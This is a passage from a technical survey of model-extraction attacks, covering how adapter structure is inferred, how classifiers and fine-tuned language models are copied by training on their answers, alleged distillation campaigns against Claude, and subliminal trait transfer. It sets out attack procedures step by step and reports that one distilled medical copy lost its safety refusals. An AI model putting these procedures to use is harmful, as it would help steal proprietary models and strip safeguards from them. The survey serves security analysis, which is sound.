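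With hard labels alone, the method identified the type correctly 25% of the time and the rank group 33% of the time, no better than guessing. It also did little better than guessing when language models wrote freely, even if the attacker could see the scores for each token. Once the service and the backbone choose different words, they are continuing different texts, so the difference between their scores no longer isolates the adapter's effect. When Yao and colleagues restricted Llama 3.1 8B to one-token answers, the method identified the type in all 36 tests and the rank group in all 27.

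In Yao and colleagues' tests on MNLI, an attacker who first inferred the adapter's type and rank and then trained a copy needed 200 queries to reach 80% agreement, while plain distillation needed 100.

Another test compared two ways of making a small adapter file to use with the public backbone. An adapter trained with the inferred structure got 35.6% of the answers right, barely better than guessing. Distilling a complete copy and then converting it to an adapter got 51.7%, but took about 4.5 times as much training. The original got 72.2%. An adapter trained with the correct structure got only 33.2%, so wrong guesses about the structure don't explain the poor result. These scores aren't a limit on copying, given the 80% agreement in the other test, but they provide no evidence that hiding an adapter's rank and type makes it harder to copy.

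### Guessing the wrong backbone

All these calculations assume that the attacker knows which public model the owner started from. Wang and colleagues measured the cost of a wrong choice in *StolenLoRA*. They attacked image classifiers with rank-4 adapters, using 10,000 queries, and trained each copy once on the owner's backbone and once on a different one:

| Task | Original's accuracy | Copy on the same backbone | Copy on a different backbone |
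|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 88.1% | 73.2% | 50.1% |
| Everyday objects | 94.5% | 89.3% | 65.0% |
| Indoor scenes | 85.5% | 82.6% | 65.1% |
| Food | 91.1% | 80.6% | 44.5% |
| Flowers | 98.7% | 87.5% | 61.2% |

The copies lost between 18 and 36 percentage points. An older attack, KnockoffNets, fell from 71.0% to 6.8% on the birds. The paper's abstract mentions a success rate of up to 96.60% "even in cross-backbone scenarios", but its results list that figure for the same backbone. The best rate with a different one was 76.09%. (Both are the copy's accuracy as a share of the original's.)

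The mismatch may not account for the whole loss, because the other backbone's features may have been less suitable for these tasks. The owner's backbone was trained on ImageNet-21k, a very large collection of labelled pictures. The other had the same architecture but was trained on a smaller collection, ImageNet-1k, by filling in hidden parts of pictures without using labels. An attacker who picked a different backbone as good as the owner's might lose less.

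Attackers can often check whether they have guessed the right encoder. For a linear head on a frozen encoder with n features, n + 1 queries give as many equations as unknowns, so practically any encoder with n features will fit the answers. With more queries, only the right encoder will still fit, apart from rounding errors.

Finlayson and colleagues showed that the space a language model's logits occupy works as a signature, and that one complete set of output scores can identify the model that produced it. An adapter that doesn't change the output matrix doesn't change this signature either. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a statistical test based on the backbone's training data. The test linked 37 of 41 public models fine-tuned from OLMo or Pythia to their backbones, with at most a one in 100 million probability of a result that strong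 arising by chance.

Using a slightly different version of the right backbone seems to matter less, at least for inferring an adapter's structure. Yao and colleagues altered only the attacker's local copy of BERT, for example by storing its weights less precisely or training it for another 100 steps. VectorHijack-SR still identified the adapter's type every time and its rank group in 63% to 82% of cases, compared with 71% for the exact backbone. Their test for detecting such differences performed no better than chance, so an attacker could not use it to confirm that the local copy matched the service's.

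## How well can a classifier's adapter be copied by training on its answers?

An attacker who can't calculate the secret adapter can train another one to give the same answers. They send inputs to the owner's service, record the replies and fine-tune a public backbone on those inputs, using the replies as labels. The quality of the copy depends mostly on where the inputs come from and which backbone the attacker starts with.

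### Copying BERT with nonsense

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, showed that the queries used to copy a classifier don't have to make sense. They fine-tuned the public model BERT-large for several tasks, then acted as the attacker, starting from a fresh copy of BERT-large. In one version of the attack, the queries were random words. For example, a sentiment classifier rated a string beginning "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance" 77% likely to be negative. Another version used real text from Wikipedia. For MNLI, whose inputs are pairs of sentences, the attacker made the second sentence by replacing three words of the first.

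| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Original's accuracy | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| MNLI | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| BoolQ | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | Training failed | 72.7% |

The attack depended on pretraining. On SQuAD, a test in which the model finds the answer to a question in a passage, a BERT-large copy trained on Wikipedia queries scored 86.1 out of 100. QANet, a network that started without pretraining, scored only 58.9 with the same queries, but reached 79.5 when trained on BERT's answers to real SQuAD questions. A network apparently needs to know how language works before it can learn the task from nonsense queries.

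The attacker didn't have to start from the same pretrained model as the owner. On SQuAD, the attacker made a better copy of the owner's BERT-large model by starting from XLNet-large, a stronger public model, than by starting from BERT-large. The XLNet-large copy scored 89.2.

Real examples of the task were far more useful than Wikipedia queries. Krishna and colleagues trained BERT-large on a tenth of MNLI's training set, about 39,000 labelled pairs, and it reached 81.9% accuracy. The best copy trained on Wikipedia queries reached 79.7% with about two million queries. Shafran and colleagues likewise found that access to data like the owner's matters more than how the attacker chooses queries.

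In *Killing One Bird with Two Stones*, Chen, He and colleagues (2021) measured how much the source of an attacker's query text affects the accuracy of the copy. One of their BERT classifiers sorted blog posts into ten topics with 97.1% accuracy. An attacker who queried it with other posts from the same collection got a copy that was 95.6% accurate. When the attacker used the same number of news articles instead, the copy was 83.1% accurate, and with half as many articles it was only 32.9% accurate.

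### Making pictures from class names

The attack in *StolenLoRA*, by Wang and colleagues, gets around a shortage of suitable inputs by generating them. Its targets are image classifiers that consist of a public vision transformer (ViT), which applies the transformer design to patches of a picture, and a secret LoRA adapter. The attacker knows the names of the classes, attaches an adapter Δ′ to a public backbone and tries to solve

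min over Δ′ of E[D(F(x), F′(x))]

Here F is the owner's model and F′ is the attacker's backbone with Δ′ attached. D measures how much their answers to a picture x differ, and E averages this difference over the kind of picture the owner's model handles. The attacker changes only the adapter.

To get the pictures, the attacker asks a language model for varied descriptions of each class, using a template that requires a subject, background, angle or pose, lighting and style. An image generator then produces one picture per description. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for the descriptions and SDXL-Turbo, a fast public generator, for the pictures.

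The descriptions improved the copy's accuracy. On a task with 67 kinds of indoor scene, it was 82.4% with the full method, 80.9% without the template and 74.7% without the language model.

### Which pictures to send

In the simple version of the attack, the attacker sends every generated picture to the owner and trains on the answers. The more elaborate version takes advantage of the fact that the attacker already knows what each picture is supposed to show:

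1. The attacker generates ten pictures per class and trains a first substitute on the intended labels, without any queries.
2. For each later round, they generate 1.5 times as many pictures as they plan to send.
3. If the substitute predicts the intended class with at least 95% confidence, the attacker keeps that label and doesn't query the picture.
4. From the remaining pictures, the attacker sends the ones with the lowest confidence to the owner.
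5. The attacker trains the substitute on both groups and starts another round, until the query budget runs out.

Suppose the attacker generates three pictures of robins. The substitute classifies one as a robin with 98% confidence, another as a robin with 60% and the third as a wren with 90%. The attacker keeps the intended label for the 98% picture. The other two are queued to be sent to the owner, with the 60% picture first because the order depends only on confidence. Wang and colleagues call the method disagreement-based, but it can leave some confident mistakes unchecked if the round's queries run out.

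The generator may also have drawn the wrong bird, so some of the intended labels are false. The attack therefore adjusts the labels during training. If q is a picture's current label, written as probabilities, and p is the substitute's prediction, the new label is

q_new = μq + (1 − μ)p

The constant μ sets how slowly labels change. With μ = 0.9, if a picture is labelled "100% robin" and the substitute predicts 20% robin and 80% wren, the label becomes 92% robin and 8% wren. More predictions like this would move the label further towards "wren". Without this step, accuracy fell from 73.2% to 70.2% on birds and from 82.6% to 81.0% on indoor scenes.

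### What 10,000 queries achieved

The owner's five rank-4 adapters ran on ViT-Base, a medium-sized vision transformer. The budget of 10,000 queries allowed about 50 per class for the 200 bird species. KnockoffNets drew its queries from three million captioned web pictures. The table gives each copy's accuracy as a percentage of the original's, with the attacker on the owner's backbone and on a different one:

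| Task | KnockoffNets, same / different | StolenLoRA, all pictures sent, same / different | StolenLoRA, selected pictures sent, same / different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 80.5 / 7.7 | 85.5 / 51.9 | 83.1 / 56.9 |
| Everyday objects | 90.7 / 43.8 | 92.8 / 54.8 | 94.5 / 68.8 |
| Indoor scenes | 92.6 / 48.9 | 96.3 / 69.2 | 96.6 / 76.1 |
| Food | 90.6 / 15.9 | 86.8 / 47.4 | 88.5 / 48.9 |
| Flowers | 77.3 / 14.4 | 95.0 / 60.1 | 88.7 / 62.0 |

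The best copy for each task reached 86% to 97% of the original's accuracy with the same backbone, and 49% to 76% with a different one.

When the attacker had the owner's backbone, the choice of attack often mattered little. KnockoffNets did better than both versions of StolenLoRA on the food task. Selecting which pictures to send helped on three tasks but hurt on birds and flowers. When the attacker had a different backbone, selection raised accuracy on all five tasks, by 1 to 13 percentage points.

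KnockoffNets shows the effect of changing the backbone most clearly, because it uses no generated pictures or adjusted labels. Its accuracy on food fell from 82.5% to 14.5%, in addition to the drop on birds mentioned earlier. Changing the attack on the same backbone made far less difference, except with DFME, which failed. DFME generates its queries from scratch and usually needs millions of them.

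StolenLoRA's biggest advantage over KnockoffNets on the same backbone was on flowers, where few of the web pictures were relevant. Its generated flowers were much closer to the owner's training pictures than the web pictures were, by a standard measure of similarity between image collections. The generated birds were closer still, but they improved the copy by only about four points. Perhaps the generator produced convincing birds without the small markings that distinguish one species from another.

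Wang and colleagues measured the copies' accuracy but not how often they agreed with the originals. The indoor-scene copy was 82.6% accurate and the original 85.5%, so the two could have agreed on as few as 68% of pictures. These results show that an attacker can copy the model's skill, but they are weaker evidence that the copy makes the same mistakes.

### The backbone or its pretraining?

The other backbone was pretrained without labels and on fewer pictures, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy. Pretraining without labels doesn't directly teach a network to separate classes, so this backbone may have been a worse starting point for a rank-4 adapter. Training an adapter on it with the true labels would test this. Without that adapter's accuracy, nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from the mismatch and how much from a worse backbone.

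Raj and Varma (2025), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, offer a comparison in which the pretraining is more alike. The secret in their main experiments is a linear task head. The attacker trains a head of their own using 5,000 ImageNet pictures and sees only hard labels. In one set of tests the attacker has the owner's backbone, and in another they use ViT-L, a large vision transformer. The two ViT backbones on the owner's side, small and medium-sized, had the same pretraining collection as ViT-L, ImageNet-21k. The table shows agreement with the original:

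| Owner's backbone | Task | Copy on the same backbone | Copy on ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Indoor scenes | 58.7% | 49.7% |
| ViT-S | Everyday objects | 61.2% | 54.2% |
| ViT-B | Indoor scenes | 51.5% | 46.8% |
| ViT-B | Everyday objects | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Indoor scenes | 41.9% | 40.2% |
| ResNet-18 | Everyday objects | 25.3% | 46.2% |

When the owner used a vision transformer, the mismatch lowered agreement by 5 to 9 percentage points, compared with a drop of 18 to 36 points on a different measure in StolenLoRA. ViT-L's greater size may have made up for part of the loss, but the gap still suggests that much of StolenLoRA's drop came from how the other backbone was pretrained. When the owner used ResNet-18, an older and much smaller network, switching the copy to ViT-L did not meaningfully lower agreement on indoor scenes and raised it by 21 points on everyday objects.

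Attackers did worse with a weak backbone than with a strong one that didn't match the classifier's. An attacker using ResNet-34 reached only 25.4% agreement with the ViT-B classifier of indoor scenes.

Tests on text also favour choosing a strong backbone over finding the right one. Chen and colleagues always gave the attacker BERT-base and varied the owner's backbone, on a task that rates the sentiment of customer reviews. The copy was 85.2% accurate when the owner also used BERT-base, and between 85.4% and 86.1% when the owner used one of five other models. Krishna and colleagues found a larger effect on MNLI, a harder task:

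| Owner's backbone | Attacker's backbone | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 77.8% |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 76.3% |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 75.7% |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 72.5% |

The attacker did better with BERT-large whichever version of BERT the owner used. Hiding the backbone's name is therefore weak protection if the attacker can download a model that is as good or better.

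Raj and Varma conclude that owners who build on large pretrained models make theft easier, since copies of those models agree with the originals more often. On CIFAR-10, a simple ten-class task, the ViT-L attacker reached 94.3% agreement with a classifier built on ViT-L and 73.2% with one built on ResNet-18. But accurate models agree often even without copying. The first pair had accuracies of 97.6% and 94.5%, so they would agree on about 92% of pictures if their mistakes were independent. The second pair had accuracies of 80.7% and 83.0%, so they would agree on about 67%. Copying added roughly two points of agreement for the ViT-L classifier and six for the ResNet-18 one, which doesn't support the conclusion.

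The ResNet-18 example also shows a copy outperforming its original, at 83.0% against 80.7%, although the attacker saw only the original's labels. A better backbone can evidently correct some of the errors in the answers it learns from.

Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 are relatively easy to copy. When the target and the copy shared the same ViT-L backbone and the attacker used 5,000 queries, the two agreed on 94.7% of CIFAR-10 images but only 58.5% of indoor scenes. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* reviews 47 papers, 38 of which used CIFAR-10, so the literature may make specialised classifiers look easier to copy than they are.

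### Hard labels and unusual inputs

Returning only the chosen class makes copying harder, though often not by much. In the simple version of StolenLoRA with the owner's backbone, the copy's accuracy on birds dropped from 75.35% with soft labels to 67.00% with hard ones. Soft labels also include the probabilities the original assigns to other species, which is probably valuable information with 200 similar classes. With the different backbone, hard labels raised accuracy on everyday objects from 51.8% to 56.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that hard labels kept the copy from learning peculiarities of the generated pictures.

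The loss was small on text tasks with fewer classes. Krishna and colleagues measured a loss of 0.1 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on MNLI, and Chen and colleagues measured at most three points on the three tasks they tried.

A copy may still behave differently from the original on inputs outside the task. Wang and colleagues gave the owner's whole training set to an attacker with the different backbone, to make the copy as close to perfect as possible. The copy's probabilities were closer to the original's on test pictures of birds and indoor scenes than on unrelated web pictures, where the two backbones' different pretraining probably had more influence.

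The SQuAD experiments suggest that some of this divergence has little to do with copying. The copy trained on Wikipedia queries matched the original's answers with a score of 86.6 on real questions, but only 59.2 on new nonsense questions. Krishna and colleagues also trained the original five times, changing only the random starting point, and the five versions matched one another with an average score of 53.0 on nonsense questions. The answers to such questions are largely arbitrary, and the copy matched the original more closely than a retrained original would have.

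None of this matters to a competitor who wants to classify birds, but it matters more to an attacker who wants a surrogate for testing unusual inputs.

### How much the answers add

The attacker in StolenLoRA could generate 10,000 pictures and train on their intended labels without querying the owner's classifier. Wang and colleagues don't report the accuracy of this baseline, so we can't tell from their results how much of the copy's accuracy came from the classifier's answers.

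*VeilTune* makes the comparison for a rank-4 adapter on RoBERTa-large. One of the training protocols it attacks, PrivTuner, reveals the hidden model's logits for any text the data owner submits, much as a service that returned logits would. The attacker knows the backbone and the adapter's shape and position. In the passive attack, they use only the logits for 32 of their own training examples. In the active attack, they add 512 unlabelled public sentences. The table gives agreement with the secret adapter:

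| Task | Local model, no queries | Logits for 32 examples | With 512 public sentences added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 90.6% | 93.2% | 97.8% |
| Yelp | 92.2% | 93.8% | 98.3% |
| AG News | 89.8% | 90.0% | 95.3% |
| RTE | 72.4% | 66.7% | 87.8% |

A few hundred relevant sentences were enough for a very close copy on the first three tasks. The active attack's copies were more accurate than the local models, by 3 to 5 points on those tasks and by 10 on RTE, where they came within two points of the original. Collecting answers from the last 100 training steps instead of one hardly changed the result. These results are for an attacker who had the right backbone, relevant text and unrounded logits, and a customer who sees only labels would probably need more queries.

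Agreement can also level off well below these figures. In the MNLI test by Yao and colleagues, plain distillation reached 80% agreement with 100 queries, but two of the three runs needed 2,000 queries to reach 82%. At the largest number of queries, average agreement was still only 79%.

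## Can a fine-tuned language model be copied from the text it writes?

Each query to a language model gives an attacker much more to train on than a query to a classifier, because a classifier picks one label from a short list, while a language model may write several hundred tokens, each chosen from tens of thousands. But a contract clause, for example, can be worded in many acceptable ways, and the attacker sees only one of the answers the model might have written.

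### From prompts to a trained copy

The attacker first needs prompts, which can come from public question sets or be written by a language model. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) started with ten factual questions and answers. They showed ChatGPT five at a time and asked for similar ones until they had 6,000 more.

*MapSteal* (Li, Zhang and Dong, 2026) uses the hidden model's replies to generate the next questions. Each reply contains an answer, an explanation and some related topics, and a program turns those topics into new questions. In one run, a question about acute appendicitis led to one about patients allergic to penicillin, and then to one about patients allergic to two kinds of antibiotic. The program discards duplicates and divides the queries evenly among its starting topics.

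It doesn't use the copy's mistakes to choose questions. In a preliminary test, Li and colleagues reworded 179 medical questions that the model they planned to train had answered incorrectly, and the model then answered 129 of them correctly. A wrong answer is therefore often poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

The attacker then collects the answers, removes the malformed ones and fine-tunes a public backbone on the rest, usually with LoRA. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the hidden model's answer, training minimises

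L_text = −Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

where P is the probability that the copy gives each token after the prompt and the earlier tokens. A token to which the copy gives 90% adds 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gives 1% adds 4.6. Training therefore has most effect where the hidden model chose words that the copy would not have chosen.

### What token probabilities add

Some services also return the probabilities of the tokens that the model considered. The attacker can then train on the whole distribution Q:

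L_prob = −Σⱼ Σᵥ Q(v | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁) log P(v | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

where v runs through the vocabulary. Suppose that after "We will send you a" the hidden model gives "refund" 60%, "replacement" 30% and "voucher" 10%. If the text happens to continue with "replacement", the first loss pushes the copy towards that word alone. The second loss teaches it all three percentages at once.

With enough randomly sampled answers, the two losses produce the same copy, because the first, averaged over many samples, equals the second. But the attacker would have to sample the same position about 100 times to estimate the 60% to within roughly five points. If the service always chooses the most probable token, "replacement" and "voucher" never appear.

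In practice, the probabilities may help less than this suggests. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, copied GPT-3.5 Turbo, which revealed probabilities for at most five candidates per token. They trained Llama 3 8B on its answers to 64 questions from PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense. The copy was 75.9% accurate with the probabilities and 76.0% with text alone. On TruthfulQA, it scored 46.3% with the probabilities and 38.1% with text alone, but the text-only score varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance.

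### Letting the copy write its own answers

Liang and colleagues think that a copy trained on a few answers tends to memorise their wording. Their alternative, locality reinforced distillation (LoRD), appeared at the ACL conference in 2025. The copy writes its own answers, and the hidden model's answer serves to judge them:

1. The copy writes two answers to a prompt.
2. After further training, the attacker checks how much the probability of each answer has changed.
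3. The answer whose probability rose more counts as the better one, since training towards the hidden model's answer also made it more likely.
4. The next training step makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely.

For example, the hidden model might write "Refunds take five working days", while the copy writes "You will have the money within a week" and "Please call our office". If training makes the copy's first answer 1.5 times as likely as before and its second 0.9 times as likely, the first is the better one, and the copy can learn from it without querying the hidden model again.

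If y⁺ is the better answer, y⁻ the worse one and y* the hidden model's, the loss is essentially

L = −log[P(y⁺)/P(y⁻)] − clip(log[P(y*)/P(y⁻)])

The second term stops the copy from drifting away from the hidden model, and the clip function limits that term's influence. While the copy's own answers are still poor, y* replaces y⁺.

The table shows the results. The BLEU scores compare each translation with a human one.

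| Task | Queries | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B before copying | Trained on text | LoRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English, BLEU | 16 | 0.313 | 0.105 | 0.245 | 0.249 |
| German to English, BLEU | 16 | 0.377 | 0.130 | 0.302 | 0.308 |
| Finnish to English, BLEU | 16 | 0.252 | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.196 |
| PIQA, accuracy | 64 | 82.8% | 62.2% | 76.0% | 78.5% |

LoRD did better than ordinary training on Finnish and PIQA, but its lead on Czech and German was within the variation between runs. It also reached its best PIQA result with 87% fewer queries.

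Llama 3 must have learned Finnish in pretraining, because sixteen examples are too few to teach it the language. The examples probably taught it mainly to output only the translation. Liang and colleagues did not train a copy on 16 human translations, so their results don't show whether GPT-3.5's answers worked better than other correct ones would have. They did find that a backbone's existing knowledge limits the copy. Among copies built on the OPT family of public models, one with 30 billion parameters translated Russian worse than one with 1.3 billion translated German.

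### Six methods compared

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested LoRD and five other attacks under the same conditions in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* Like LoRD, two of the five, SODA and GAD, use the copy's own answers. SODA pairs each of the copy's answers with the hidden model's answer and trains the copy to prefer the hidden model's. GAD trains a second network to distinguish the copy's answers from the hidden model's, then uses that network's output to train the copy.

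The original was Llama 3.3 70B, each copy started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and each attack had 1,000 queries. Accuracy is an average over six general benchmarks. Similarity is a rescaled BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of words in two texts.

| Method | Accuracy | Similarity to the original's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training on text | 61.1% | 0.337 |
| SODA | 61.1% | 0.338 |
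| Model Leeching | 61.1% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | 59.1% | 0.349 |
| LoRD | 57.4% | 0.289 |
| GAD | 55.8% | 0.148 |

None of the more elaborate methods produced a meaningfully more accurate copy than plain training on text. Model Leeching, which trains only on the final answer extracted from the hidden model's reply, produced a copy that was equally accurate but wrote quite differently. That would be good enough for a competitor, but not for someone who wants a faithful surrogate.

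The comparison ranks the attacks but doesn't show how much any of them copied, because Liu and colleagues do not list the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B before training. With plain training, raising the number of queries from 100 to 10,000 hardly changed the copy's accuracy, so there may have been little to gain. At 10,000 queries, the copy's answers also became much less similar to the original's. LoRD's advantage may be limited to attacks with very few queries, or to models that have not yet learned to follow instructions.

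### Medical knowledge for a few dollars

In *MapSteal*, the hidden model was GPT-4.1 and the copies were Qwen3.5 models with rank-16 adapters. About 500 questions and answers raised the 4-billion-parameter copy's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 62.1% to 66.7%. Its average over three medical tests rose from 45.2% to 48.9%. In cybersecurity, the gains were 0.9 to 2.6 percentage points.

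More than half of the medical gain came from the first 40 examples, which raised the average to 47.3%. Raghavendra and colleagues found that improvements in formatting level off after about 100 examples, so part of this gain may come from better formatting. The other 460 or so examples added 1.6 points, which could reflect medical knowledge. Li and colleagues did not compare the copies with models trained on human-written answers.

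Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, copied Meditron-7B, which its developers made by training the public model Llama 2 further on medical texts. Jahan and Sun sent Meditron-7B 48,000 questions from public datasets and used 25,000 of the answers to train a rank-8 adapter on a different base model, Llama 3 8B.

The paper's cost estimate of about $12 is probably too low. Training took 16 hours on an A100 GPU, which costs $32 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. The queries involved 27.8 million tokens, which would cost up to $70 at the output price of Cursor's Composer 2.5. The total would then be up to about $100, which is still very little for a copy of a medical model.

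It is less clear that they obtained one. They compared the models' answers to 1,000 harmless medical questions:

| Models compared | BERTScore | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Copy and Meditron | 0.416 | 0.348 |
| Untrained Llama 3 and Meditron | 0.495 | 0.320 |
| Copy and untrained Llama 3 | 0.541 | 0.509 |

Training moved Llama 3's answers further from Meditron's by BERTScore but slightly closer by cosine similarity, which compares the meaning of whole sentences. Jahan and Sun cite 0.541 and 0.509 in their discussion as the copy's similarity to Meditron, but in their results these figures are the copy's similarity to untrained Llama 3. They don't report accuracy on medical questions. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the $12 attempt worked.

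The change in safety was much clearer. On 50 requests for harmful medical help, an automatic filter rated 86% of the copy's answers unsafe, compared with 66% for Meditron and 46% for untrained Llama 3. The training questions were all harmless, so Meditron's answers gave the copy little chance to learn when to refuse. By contrast, Gudibande and colleagues found that training on varied conversations with ChatGPT made their copies less toxic. Which parts of a model's behaviour carry over seems to depend on what the attacker asks.

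### Does imitation copy ability or just style?

By 2023, several groups had trained small public models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models almost matched ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output from public websites and chat servers. Human judges rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's.

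The copies had learned ChatGPT's style very well. When ChatGPT answered with a list, a copy did so 81% of the time, compared with 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. But they had not gained its knowledge. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, where ChatGPT scored 31:

| Backbone | Before copying | After varied conversations | After 6,000 similar questions |
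|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

General imitation made both models worse at factual questions. Training on similar questions closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and nearly two thirds for the larger one.

The objection is much weaker for a customized model on a public backbone. Gudibande and colleagues blamed the failure on the gap between LLaMA and the much stronger model behind ChatGPT. An attacker who has the owner's backbone does not face that gap, and usually wants to copy just one skill. Gudibande and colleagues also warned that companies relying on "off-the-shelf LMs with proprietary fine-tuning datasets" may be more vulnerable to imitation.

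Later results also show that training on another model's text can add a great deal of ability. In the *D-QRELO* experiments, the Qwen3 8B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs was far better at competition mathematics than its backbone, a gain that a more confident tone can't explain. But R1's outputs include its step-by-step reasoning, which gives a copy much more to learn from than a final answer. An owner can withhold much of that material by hiding the reasoning.

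Facts are harder to copy than skills. If an owner has trained a model on internal documents, the attacker has to ask about each fact they want, and may not know which questions to ask.

### The campaigns against Claude

In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude:

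| Developer | Exchanges | What the prompts aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewriting of politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, tool use, computer use, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

These are one company's allegations against its competitors. Lichtenberg (2026) places them in a long debate about how to distinguish fraud from normal industry practice.

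According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which produced step-by-step training examples. It also had Claude grade answers against set criteria, so the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A customer of a fine-tuned model could try the same methods. For example, if a legal model still follows general instructions, an attacker can have it grade drafts written by the attacker's own model.

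The scale of the campaigns is consistent with the 2023 finding that broad imitation needs enormous amounts of data. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges, which focused on coding and tool use, are about 150 times the number of conversations and answers that Gudibande and colleagues collected. Anthropic does not report how much any of the three developers' models improved, so the disclosure is better evidence that competitors value such data than that training on it worked. Claude is also a strong general model that these developers could not download, whereas anyone can download the backbone of a customized public model.

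### Starting from the owner's backbone

None of these studies tested an attacker who started from the hidden model's own backbone:

| Source | Original | Starting point of the copy | How the original relates to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gudibande and colleagues | ChatGPT | GPT-2, LLaMA | Stronger general model |
| Liang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mainly Llama 3 8B | Stronger general model |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Larger general model from the same family |
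| Li and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3.5, 2B to 9B | Stronger general model |
| Jahan and Sun | Meditron-7B | Llama 3 8B | Customized model on a different backbone |
| Anthropic | Claude | The developers' own models | Stronger general model |

Using the owner's backbone should make copying easier. A hidden model shares much of its behavior with its backbone, such as how it phrases a greeting or lays out a list. An attacker with a different backbone has to train the copy to reproduce this behavior as well as the customization. A copy built on the same backbone already has it, so nearly all of the training signal comes from tokens that the delta made more likely. The attacker would therefore probably need fewer queries, but this is inferred from how the loss works, and how many fewer is unknown.

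*Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) describes a related attack that recovers a hidden model's fine-tuning examples by comparing it with a public model. The attack works with any reasonably capable public model, but it works better with the hidden model's actual backbone.

### Traits in unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. A teacher model with some trait, such as a preference for cats, writes text unrelated to that trait. A student model trained on this text sometimes acquires the trait.

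Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with public models. They told Qwen2.5 7B to love a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only the answers that contained nothing but numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of them, without the instruction about the animal. They then asked this copy for its favourite animal. In one setting, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

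A short calculation shows why shared starting weights can have this effect. Let Δ be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the backbone's. Let J be a matrix that describes how strongly each weight affects the backbone's outputs on the attacker's prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the backbone's by about JΔ. If the student starts from the same backbone and takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

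Δ′ = ηJᵀJΔ

where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

Δ · Δ′ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from the teacher's change. It moves partly towards it unless the two models' outputs are the same on all the prompts.

The following example uses a model with two weights and the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The backbone's weights are (1, 1), so its output for the input (2, 1) is 3. The owner wants the output to be 4. One training step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights to (1.2, 1.1), which raises the output to 3.5.

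An attacker who asks only about (1, 1) gets the answer 2.3, whereas the backbone answers 2. One training step at the same rate changes the attacker's weights to (1.03, 1.03). This raises the attacker's answer to (2, 1) from 3 to 3.09, although they never asked about that input. Another attacker starts from a different backbone, with weights (0.4, 2.1). It answers 2.5 to (1, 1), and training it towards 2.3 lowers its answer to (2, 1) from 2.9 to 2.84, further from the owner's goal.

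The student is certain to improve on the teacher's own task only under these conditions:

- The teacher and the student start from identical weights.
- The teacher's change comes from one small gradient step on its task, and the student also takes one small step.
- The student trains on the teacher's numerical outputs, such as logits, and not on sampled text.
- The outputs differ from the backbone's on at least some of the prompts, which can otherwise be about anything.

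An attacker who knows the backbone can meet the first condition, and may meet the third if the service returns logits. But the guarantee no longer applies, because a real delta and a real copy each come from thousands of training steps. LoRA weakens the guarantee further, because the adapter's random starting values limit the directions in which the student can move at first.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is unreliable outside these conditions. A preference for cats transferred best with rank-8 adapters and one for eagles with rank-64 adapters, while a preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning and didn't occur in Llama 3.1. Nief and colleagues suggest that a model can either learn the number patterns directly or adopt the preference that produced them, and that some adapters happen to adopt the preference.

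The result also depended on the student's system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. The 50.4% for wolves came from a student with the same system prompt in training and testing. When Nief and colleagues removed the prompt for the test, the figure was 12.9%. This would hardly hinder an attacker, who can give the copy the system prompt they used in training.

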